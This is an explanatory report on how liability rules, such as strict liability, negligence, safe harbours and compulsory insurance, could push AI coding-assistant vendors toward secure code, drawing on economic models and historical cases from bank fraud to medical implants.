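In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability rules for accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent. If the injurer spends x on precautions and the victim spends y, the socially best outcome minimizes x + y + p(x, y)L, where p(x, y) is the chance of an accident given that spending and L is the resulting loss. Under strict liability with full compensation, the injurer bears the whole loss and takes the right amount of care, but the victim has no financial reason to take any.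 Under negligence, the injurer avoids liability by taking the required care, so the victim bears the remaining losses and takes care too. Strict liability also leads both sides to take the right amount of care if a careless victim recovers nothing.

A weakness of negligence is that a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a risky activity. A vendor that met the legal standard of care could keep selling its assistant for uses whose risks outweigh their benefits. Strict liability would add the resulting losses to the vendor's costs.

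Patients can do almost nothing to prevent a breach, so prevention depends on the vendor and the deployer. If the law split every loss equally between them, each would gain only half of what its precautions saved, and might skip some that were worth buying. If the law exempted one of them, that company would have no legal incentive to take precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems generally, and adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among their makers and users.

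### Why buyers do not pay for security

Liability would matter less if customers paid more for secure products. The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why they may not, using the example of used cars. The same reasoning applies to coding assistants. Suppose a secure assistant is worth $300 a year to a customer and costs $260 to supply, while an insecure one is worth $200 and costs less. If half the assistants on sale are secure but customers can't tell which, they will pay about $250 for any of them. The secure vendor loses $10 on each sale, so it leaves the market or drops its precautions. Customers then get only insecure assistants, although they would have paid enough to cover the cost of a secure one.

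Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this idea to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He added that software companies gain so much from reaching the market first that it is rational for them to release a product early and fix it later. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that many people now think the market for software security is broken, because buyers cannot judge how secure a product is and makers pay little when it turns out to be insecure.

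Published test scores, such as those from Endor Labs, make security easier to observe. But they cannot solve the other problem Anderson describes: the people who choose a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. Even if the booking firm understood the scores perfectly, it would be paying for the assistant while the patients bore the risk to their privacy.

### Training and review in 100,000 apps

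These ideas can imply that different companies should be liable. In an invented example, people use one vendor's assistant to build 100,000 apps, each with a 1% chance per year of a breach that costs $200,000. The expected loss per year is $2,000 per app, or $200 million in total.

The vendor could spend $5 million training its model to choose secure defaults, or each deployer could pay a specialist to review its app.

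| Precaution | Cost per app | Yearly chance of a breach | Yearly saving per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-default training | $50 | Falls from 1% to 0.6% | $800 |
| Manual review, used alone | $1,500 | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $1,000 |

Training costs $5 million and saves $80 million in the first year. Review prevents more breaches and saves $100 million, but it costs $150 million. Under the Hand formula, the vendor would be negligent if it skipped the training, but a deployer would not be if it skipped the review.

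The result for training does not depend much on the exact numbers. Training would pay for itself even if it cut the risk only from 1% to 0.975%. If vendors split the market equally and each had to spend $5 million, training would still be worthwhile with up to 16 vendors.

Review becomes worthwhile when a breach would cost more. If a breach would cost $1 million, as it might for an app that holds medical records, review alone reduces expected losses by $5,000, well above its $1,500 price. Even after the training, review would save $3,000 if it halved the remaining risk. The vendor is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for an ordinary app, such as a café menu, but the owner of a high-risk app should also pay for a review.

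### Deployers who cannot pay

In principle, making only deployers liable could still lead to the training, because they would pay the vendor extra for a safer assistant. A deployer that faced the whole $200,000 loss would pay $50 more for an assistant that saved it $800.

A deployer with only $10,000 to lose would not pay $50 for the training. It could lose no more than it had, whatever a court awarded, so the training would be worth only 0.4% of $10,000, or $40, to it. If all 100,000 deployers were in this position, none would pay for the training, and society would lose $800 per app to save $50. A deployer would need at least $12,500 in assets to have a reason to pay.

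A party that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause ignores the part it cannot pay, so liability neither compensates the victim in full nor makes the injurer careful enough. Shavell described this judgment-proof problem in 1986. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among companies that sell legal services provided by AI, many of which are young and have little money. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the effect.

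One remedy is to require deployers to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm gains little by insuring against damages it would never pay. In the example, a policy covering the whole loss would cost at least $2,000 a year, or $1,200 if the firm used the better-trained assistant. The firm would then pay the extra $50 for that assistant to save $800 on its premium. But insurance has this effect only if the insurer charges less for the better-trained assistant, and no insurer is known to do so.

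Compulsory insurance would also stop some people from publishing apps. If an app were worth $1,500 a year to its owner and users, it would not be worth publishing with a $2,000 premium. On these figures that is the right result, because the risk to other people would outweigh the app's value. With the safer assistant, the premium and the training would together cost $1,250, so the app would be worth publishing.

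The other remedy is to make the vendor liable, since it is more likely to have the money.

### Formal models

Economists have built mathematical models of software liability that include factors the example leaves out, such as prices and customers' reactions. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models a vendor selling a program whose users must install fixes, or patches, when someone finds a vulnerability. Sometimes attackers strike before a patch exists, in what is called a zero-day attack. The paper compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses from zero-day attacks, making it pay users' patching costs, and setting a security standard by law.

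Making the vendor pay for losses did little for overall welfare in the short run, when the vendor could not change the program. In the long run, when it could invest in security, the effect depended on how common zero-day attacks were. If they were rare enough, liability for losses could increase both security spending and welfare, though a legal standard could be better still. If they were common, liability for losses remained ineffective, and the best policy was to make the vendor pay part of the patching costs, if those costs were not too high. *Incentive-Based Software Security* (2023) cites other models in which liability can discourage security spending.

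The missing access rule resembles a zero-day flaw because nobody knew about it before the attacker did, which is a reason to doubt that damages alone are the best policy. Under an equivalent of patch liability, the vendor would help pay to find and add the access rules its assistant had left out, before anyone exploited the gaps. But the model fits a coding assistant imperfectly. In the model, users install a patch written by the vendor, whereas the booking firm has to repair its own app, and the main victims of the clinic breach are not the vendor's customers.

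Newer economic models deal with AI more directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms then choose their own safety spending before competing for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because the firms will pay more for it.

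The provider may nevertheless spend too little, even when the firms would collectively pay for more. It bears the full cost of the training, but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. In the model, legal minimum standards for either the provider or the firms never reduce total safety spending, although very strict ones can drive companies out of the market. Larger fines for accidents increase total safety spending.

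Tsoy also considers a version in which the provider is liable for accidents, and describes the results as similar. This is consistent with Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if two parties can bargain cheaply, they have reason to agree on the cheapest precaution whichever of them is liable, and adjust the price. However, the booking firm accepts standard terms rather than bargaining, knows little about the assistant's security, and may lack the assets to pay damages. The patients take no part in any bargain. The law's choice of who is liable matters most under these conditions.

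*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak legal standard can make an AI product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue. Suppose that without regulation the developer would contribute 4 units of safety and the specialist 6. A law then requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference, and the product ends up with 9 units of safety instead of 10. Appropriate standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off.

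The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act resembles the arrangement that backfires, since it makes many deployers responsible for their apps but probably does not require assistants to write secure code. But the danger may be smaller than the model predicts. Tsoy does not find the effect in a model that includes competition between the specialist firms and uses a different cost formula. Neither model has been fitted to data about coding assistants.

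Holding users liable can also lead developers to improve their products, though it may first reduce use. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, consider a medical AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. A doctor who follows its wrong advice about one of these patients may be liable. As this liability rises from a low level, doctors at first use the AI less for the group. As it rises further, the developer makes the AI more accurate for these patients, and doctors use it more again. By analogy, modest liability for deployers might only discourage them from using coding assistants in medicine, while heavier liability might lead to better assistants. But the doctors in the model know how accurate the AI is, while most owners of small apps don't know how secure their code is.

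### Strict liability or negligence?

Either strict liability or negligence could make training the model worthwhile for the vendor in the example, but the costs would be very different. The table assumes that the vendor trains the model whenever doing so saves it money.

| Rule for the vendor | Does it train the model? | Its yearly cost per app |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $0 |
| Negligence, if courts expect the training | Yes | $50 |
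| Strict liability for 10% of each loss | Yes | $170 |
| Strict liability for the whole loss | Yes | $1,250 |

Strict liability for 6.25% of each loss would be enough to cover the cost of the training. Full strict liability adds $1,200 per app for the breaches that still happen. If the vendor passed all its costs on to customers, a $240 yearly subscription would rise to $290 under negligence and to $1,490 under full strict liability.

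Without strict liability, deployers and victims would still bear that $1,200 loss, so its supporters would say the price should include it. But unless the vendor can tell risky apps from harmless ones, the café owner has to pay for breaches at clinics. Full strict liability for the vendor could also make deployers careless. The owner of the medical app would have no financial reason to buy a $1,500 review if the vendor paid for every breach.

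Strict liability is most attractive when a victim cannot find out what went wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls it a viable option for AI whose complexity hides any negligence, but acknowledges that the law has seldom gone that far. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply strict liability when the AI served as a plain tool, and compare the two sides' fault when a person had a real chance to judge what the AI was doing. Under that approach, the booking firm's share of the liability would depend on whether its owner could have understood the database settings.

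The law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky favour product liability for insecure software. They argue that it gives companies better incentives than negligence and narrows the gap in knowledge between the industry and the courts, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). A court would compare the software with a reasonable alternative design, so the claimant would not have to reconstruct the developer's decisions. This test is less strict than it sounds, because deciding which alternative was reasonable reintroduces much of the Hand formula. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sharkey also considers product liability one of the most promising approaches to AI.

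Supporters of a negligence rule prefer that courts examine how the developer worked. As Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, they argue that software is too complex and varied for a court to judge from the code alone. Musser would treat software development like medicine or law, with liability for malpractice, and would allow suits only by people who have a contract with the developer or a relationship close to one. This would protect developers from ruinous claims by millions of strangers, but it would also probably leave the patients with no claim against the vendor, whose choices affected them most.

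Musser also objects that most proposals cover only flaws that attackers exploit. CrowdStrike would not be liable under such a rule for the update that crashed millions of computers, because no attacker was involved. Developers might also rush out badly tested patches for minor vulnerabilities, since they would be liable for an attack but not for a crash caused by the patch.

The disagreement over whether software liability should follow product liability or negligence is old. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), the Atlantic Council's review of the literature, found little sign of an emerging consensus.

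### Safe harbours

Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, combines several of these ideas in *Standards for Software Liability*. His proposal has three parts:

- A list of well-known mistakes, such as default passwords, would make a developer liable almost automatically if one of them caused harm.
- For other flaws, courts would ask whether the developer had rejected a reasonable and safer design.
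- A developer that had followed sound practices would have a safe harbour against liability for flaws that were hard to detect.

The list would draw on a catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which had 934 entries when Dempsey wrote. The first part covers what *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) calls "easy stuff that the vendor should have found and fixed". Missing authorisation is in MITRE's catalogue, so the booking app's flaw could well qualify. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey says he is thinking mainly of lawsuits between businesses, and argues that leaving courts to define reasonable security case by case would take decades.

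The booking firm would count as the developer under this proposal because it publishes the app. To hold the vendor liable, a legislature would have to define an assistant as defective if it makes the listed mistakes too often. It would also have to decide what rate is acceptable, since every current model makes some of them.

A safe harbour needs a clear standard, and existing ones are vague. Dempsey complains that developers define their own risks under NIST's secure development framework and are then assessed on whether they have dealt with them. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the law professor Bryan Choi also doubts that NIST's standards offer a quick solution, although Ohio relied on them for a data breach safe harbour in 2018. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* makes the opposite complaint about more detailed rules, objecting to the government telling people how to write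 code.

For a coding assistant, the standard could be a score on a security test. The test would have to be private and change regularly, because models can recall the answers to public ones, as Endor Labs found. Even a good test would give vendors little reason to do better than the pass mark. Suppose a new training method would cut the yearly risk in the example from 0.6% to 0.4% for another $5 million. It would save $40 million, so a vendor under full strict liability would buy it, but a vendor already in the safe harbour would gain nothing until the government raised the standard.

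A safe harbour gives the vendor certainty at the victims' expense. Even with training, the example has about 600 breaches a year, costing $120 million. If the vendor is immune and many deployers are judgment-proof, the people whose data the apps held bear most of that loss.

### The deployer's share

Schneier argues in his 2026 essay that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline later claimed that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline to the promise. Schneier points out that if companies could escape liability by blaming an AI, they would have a reason to replace careful human workers with it.

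In the clinic example, this would make the booking firm answer for the assistant's code as if an employee had written it. That is a good rule for the firm's dealings with the clinics and patients, because otherwise a firm could lower its legal risk by not reading its code. But unlike Air Canada, which could pay for its chatbot's mistakes, the booking firm probably can't pay for 40,000 stolen records. Holding the firm responsible also doesn't rule out a claim against the vendor. In an older essay, *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier wrote that neither the software vendor nor the owner of the network should bear all the liability.

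If liability is shared, someone has to decide the shares, and juries may do this in unexpected ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors in invented cases of harm involving AI, one of them about lost data. At first they could assign part of the fault to the AI itself, and 36% did. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user in between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

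Real jurors hear evidence and discuss it, so they may behave differently. But if they did the same in the clinic case, some of the assistant's share would move to the booking firm. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patients would lose that money if the firm were bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. Under that rule, a careless vendor, rather than the patients, would bear the risk of the firm's bankruptcy.

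### Cost, entry and open-source software

Opponents of liability worry about lawsuits as well as damages. In the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, Pugh, a policy expert, warns that people could exploit ambiguous rules for money and sue good and bad companies alike. Steven Lipner considers lawsuits the wrong way to improve software security. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), he recommends requiring companies to disclose how they develop their products. Disclosure would help buyers judge security but would not compensate anyone.

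A limit on damages could reduce the cost without removing the incentive. In the example, training is worth buying as long as the vendor might owe more than $12,500 per breach. A legal cap of $20,000 would therefore still lead the vendor to train its model, but a contractual cap of $100 would not. But even under the $20,000 cap, a victim who lost $200,000 could recover at most a tenth of that from the vendor.

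New vendors face a different problem, because training costs the same however few customers they have. A vendor whose customers build 5,000 apps would have to spend $1,000 per app to save $800. Skipping the training would not be negligent under the Hand formula, but a law that required it of every vendor could force this one out of the market. The vendor might avoid the expense by licensing a model that a larger company had already trained, but it would then depend on a competitor.

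Open-source developers are the least able to absorb liability, because they charge nothing and so cannot spread the cost over customers. In 2021, researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free program for recording what software does. Musser reports that up to 93% of cloud servers used it and that one American government agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw. The volunteers who maintained Log4j could not have paid for damage on that scale, and the threat of a lawsuit might only have persuaded them to stop maintaining it.

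The 2023 strategy's exemption for open-source developers could extend to AI models that anyone can download for free. Liability could instead fall on a vendor that sells an assistant running on such a model. Exempting that vendor too would let it charge less than competitors that had to pay for breaches, even if its assistant wrote less secure code. But if the booking firm downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, there would be no vendor to sue.

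## What happened when liability or security duties were shifted before?

Earlier shifts of liability partly support the theory that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Banks suffered less cash-machine fraud where they had to refund it, and medical device makers introduced safer products after lawsuits. But when patients with failed implants sued the suppliers of the raw material, many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. None of these cases involves AI-written code, and only some of the studies can separate the effect of a new rule from other changes at the time.

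### Cash-machine fraud

In the early 1990s, American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals differently. The Federal Reserve required American banks to refund them unless the bank could prove that the customer was cheating, a rule it made after a court had accepted a customer's word over that of her bank's experts. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), British banks told customers who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

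Anderson writes in *Why Information Security is Hard* that American banks had much less fraud than European banks and spent less on security. The American liability rule encouraged some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

One British theft shows how the burden of proof could affect security. A bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. If the bank had been required to refund the £8,600, it would have had a reason to investigate.

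As an expert for customers suing British banks, Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied victims' statements. He did not measure how much of the difference between the countries came from the liability rule.

Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* looks for the same pattern in crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to types of fraud for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, and $11.5 billion to types for which they usually are not. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of liability. Investment scams alone account for $4.6 billion of the larger figure, and they may be harder to stop than card fraud, whoever is liable. Victims whose banks have refunded them also have less reason to report a loss.

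Like a bank, a tool vendor controls a system its customers cannot inspect, and it can see patterns across many customers. But a bank hears about a fraud as soon as a customer disputes a withdrawal, whereas a vendor may never learn that its assistant caused a breach. A disputed withdrawal also has an exact value, unlike a stolen medical record.

### Chip cards

In October 2015, the American card networks changed their rules to encourage banks and shops to adopt chip cards. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, which makes the card very hard to copy. Before the change, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. Afterwards, the shop paid for counterfeit fraud if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no chip reader. The bank still paid if both or neither had adopted the technology.

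The new rule gave shops a strong incentive to accept chip payments. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) found that, for purchases made without a PIN in the year after the change, shops lost about $2 to fraud per $1 million of chip purchases, compared with more than $900 per $1 million when the terminal read the card's magnetic stripe. The chip's share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

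Fraud in shops fell at first, while fraud online and by phone rose. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total went up.

The improvement in shops did not last on all networks. The table shows the amount of in-person fraud per $100 of in-person spending on ordinary debit cards. The figures come from *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) and an update from the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank.

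| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa and similar networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, networks that usually require a PIN | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa and similar networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, networks that usually require a PIN | 1.1 cents | About 1.6 cents | 2.2 cents |

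On the Visa-type networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents per $100 in 2017 and then returned to its old level. One likely reason is that cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copied the stripe onto a fake card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal read the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. Both countries had also introduced PINs, which protect lost and stolen cards.

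It is less clear how much fraud moved online because of the chip. Many other countries had a surge in online fraud soon after they adopted chips. But Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, finds that the American rate of online debit card fraud was already rising before 2015 and did not rise much faster afterwards. This may be because criminals could still steal easily in shops. None of these studies can isolate the effect of the new rule, because it applied to most shops in the country at once, leaving no good comparison group.

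The card networks' rule resembles Dempsey's proposal to make developers liable for a list of well-known mistakes. A similar rule could make a tool vendor pay for a breach if its tool didn't check for database tables that strangers can read. It would be easy to establish whether the tool had this check, and vendors might add one as quickly as shops adopted chip terminals. But if the check only gave a warning that users could dismiss, many would publish open tables anyway, just as terminals kept accepting magnetic stripes.

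The rule also made some small and medium-sized shops pay for fraud while they waited for the certification their new terminals needed to process chip payments. Small tool vendors could likewise be liable while they waited for certification if the law protected only certified vendors.

### Medical implants

The implant cases are the closest warning for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Its implants contained a plastic made by DuPont. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking apart and damaging bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont instead.

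Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and their spouses over implants that each contained about five cents' worth of its material. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the sales. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

Until then, implant makers had borne most of the risk. DuPont had told them that its materials were not made for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgement. It also had the legal protection component suppliers usually get. Suppliers learned from the lawsuits that they could spend millions of dollars even if those protections held.

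DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling material for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to honour them.

To measure the effect on new products, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had their own safety problems. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes a general loss of interest in implants a less likely cause. The suppliers' own patenting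 did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of materials for medical implants from liability unless they helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. The researchers present this recovery as suggestive evidence of the exemption's effect, not a precise estimate of it.

They explain the suppliers' withdrawal with a simple model, which also applies to a coding assistant. Suppose the most that clinic app makers would each pay for the assistant is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 a year, and serving one more customer costs the vendor nothing. The most profitable price is $500, and half of them buy. If each customer also adds $400 in expected liability, the most profitable price rises to $700 and only 30% buy. Above $1,000 of expected liability, no price is profitable,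 so the vendor stops selling to clinic app makers and keeps selling to everyone else.

Galasso and Luo warn that the same thing could happen in AI. They expect suppliers to be most likely to withdraw when the harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if they had to pay for it. Both conditions apply to the booking firm. A model developer that had to defend itself against 40,000 patients might forbid customers to build medical apps, or serve only hospitals and large software companies. The booking firm might then switch to a free model that it could run itself, and that model might write less secure code.

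AI developers differ from implant suppliers in two ways. Implants were worth only 0.005% of what suppliers earned from other industries, whereas coding is a major use of AI models, so developers have much more to lose by withdrawing entirely. They are more likely to abandon particular uses, such as medical records. DuPont also had little opportunity to prevent the injuries, because Vitek had designed the implant and chosen the material. A model developer can train its model to write access rules, so liability could lead it to improve the product instead of withdrawing it.

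### Lawsuits against device makers

Lawsuits had a milder effect when patients sued the companies that had designed the devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon afterward. The decline did not spread to other product categories, and the companies kept patenting at the same pace.

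The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries, and the companies' patents dealt with safety more often.

Lawsuits might concentrate on products that were already in decline, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used two changes that affected lawsuits for unrelated reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration had kept some reports of device failures in a database it did not disclose to the public, which made lawsuits over those devices less likely. In 2008, the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Both comparisons confirmed that lawsuits reduced the number of new products.

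A vendor whose assistant designs, builds and hosts an app is more like these device makers than like DuPont. The results suggest that lawsuits might delay some of the vendor's new features for a few years but make later versions safer. However, device makers faced claims for deaths and injuries, which are usually much larger than claims over a data breach.

### Small aircraft

Reducing a manufacturer's liability can make users more careful. By the early 1990s, American makers of small planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making such planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994, Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Owners and pilots then bore losses they could previously have recovered from the manufacturer.

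*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit to study how people reacted to the law. It compared planes above and below the limit, before and after the law, accounting for age and model. A manufacturer could do little to change the design of a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in accidents probably came from the people who flew and maintained the plane.

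They found that the law reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives the published version's figure as 13.6%. Owners retired some old planes and flew much less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such improvement. Cessna started making small planes again soon after the law actually passed.

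This is good evidence that the people who use a dangerous product respond to liability. It doesn't show that manufacturers would design equally safe new planes without the threat of lawsuits, because the study held the design constant.

The booking firm also has less reason to be careful than a pilot, who may die in a crash, because the firm's carelessness mostly harms its patients. Pilots have a licence and regular training, but the firm's owner may not be able to read the code. The aircraft case therefore supports making deployers responsible for checks they can understand, such as a simple login test. A vendor has little control over an app that a customer built years ago and never updated, so an age limit like the one for aircraft could keep old claims from accumulating without protecting the vendor from claims about its current assistant.

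### Bans on default passwords

Some laws require secure defaults rather than relying on lawsuits. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. Its operators used the devices to knock websites offline. The devices' owners often noticed nothing, so they had little reason to change their passwords, even though the attacks harmed other people.

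California and the United Kingdom have made manufacturers of connected devices responsible for security steps they used to leave to customers. California's law took effect in January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the manufacturer can comply by giving each device its own password or making the user set one before first use. Only public officials can enforce the law. The United Kingdom has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

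There is little public evidence on how well manufacturers comply with the password rules. The British law also requires them to tell people how to report vulnerabilities, which outsiders can check more easily. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that fewer than 10% of consumer device makers worldwide had a public policy for such reports in 2018, and about a third had one in 2024. The increase began before the law took effect.

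No study seems to have isolated either ban's effect on attacks. Manufacturers often sell the same device in many countries, so a Californian rule may also change devices sold in Texas. Comparing the two states would then miss the benefit.

The password bans are a good model for some rules about coding assistants, but not all. An inspector can easily check whether every camera has the same password. A law could just as clearly require a hosting platform to keep new database tables closed until the user opens them. It would be much harder to require a model to write secure access rules, because no current model does so every time.

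### Federal Trade Commission orders

The FTC has also made manufacturers responsible for weak defaults, through cases against individual companies. ASUS advertised that its routers would protect customers from hackers, but shipped them with "admin" as the username and password, and with flaws in the feature customers used to reach their files over the internet. In 2014, attackers got into more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. Under a 2016 settlement, ASUS had to run a security programme with independent audits every two years for 20 years, and to tell customers about security updates. The settlement did not require ASUS to pay the people whose files were exposed.

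The FTC sued D-Link in 2017 over similar flaws in its routers and cameras, including login details written permanently into the camera software. A federal judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's security was unfair to consumers, because the FTC had not identified anyone harmed, but let some claims about misleading advertising continue. D-Link settled in 2019 without a fine and agreed to test its software for vulnerabilities before release and to undergo outside assessments for ten years.

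No study has compared the two companies' later security with that of similar companies, so the effect of the orders is unknown. The orders did not end the problem. In 2025, the security company GreyNoise reported that attackers had taken control of thousands of ASUS routers, though the number might have been higher without the order.

A similar order against a tool vendor could require it to test the code its assistant writes and correct common mistakes. This would suit the problem better than a fine because it would improve the code for all of the vendor's customers. But the D-Link ruling shows that a case can fail when data was exposed but nobody can prove it was stolen, as in the Lovable and Moltbook incidents.

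### Breach notification laws

California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and most other states soon passed their own. Before these laws, a company could often keep a breach secret and leave its customers to deal with the consequences. The laws required companies to send notices at their own expense, which put their reputations at risk, but generally did not require them to compensate anyone.

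Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. This accounted for national trends and for lasting differences between states.

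The effect is modest, and the complaint data cannot show why it occurred. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing notices, or victims may have protected themselves sooner. Many victims also never complain to the FTC or never learn how a thief got their details.

Notification laws put pressure on the company that held the data rather than the maker of the faulty software. A notice to the patients would name the clinic or the booking firm but probably not the coding assistant, so its vendor's reputation would hardly suffer. Governments could require firms to report to a public database which assistant wrote the code that failed. The medical device study suggests this could also lead to more lawsuits, since patients were less likely to sue over devices whose failures were hidden from the public.

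### When did shifting the cost work?

The more successful shifts put the cost on a company that could change the product and find out when it failed. American banks could redesign their own systems and heard about every disputed withdrawal. Device makers could change their designs, and they introduced safer products. The aircraft law worked for a related reason, since only pilots could still do much to make an 18-year-old plane safer.

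Suppliers withdrew when they earned almost nothing from the risky use, could do little to make it safer, and the company that could have made it safer was bankrupt. Winning in court did not bring them back, because legal defense costs alone made the business unprofitable. Chip cards spread quickly, but criminals kept using the magnetic stripe and may have moved more of their theft online.

On this evidence, liability is more likely to be effective when it falls on a vendor that builds and hosts the clinic app than on a separate developer that only supplies the model. The vendor can close the patient table by default and see which apps leave theirs open. The developer can train its model to write better access rules, but it may not know which apps contain medical records, and it could decide that it is cheaper to refuse medical customers.

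## Would liability lead vendors to train models that write secure code by default?

Liability would probably lead tool vendors to prevent well-known mistakes such as the missing access rule, especially if they also host the finished apps. It is less likely to lead them to train a model that writes secure code whatever the user asks for. Researchers have trained models to write safer code without making them worse at programming, but the trained models still fail most security-sensitive tasks. Vendors can also lower their legal risk more cheaply by adding instructions, scans or warnings. They have little reason to do even that unless victims can trace breaches to their assistants.

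### From damages to fewer breaches

Liability will protect the patients only if the vendor expects to pay damages and spends money on the assistant to avoid them. That spending must also reduce the flaws in the code, and fewer flaws must lead to fewer breaches.

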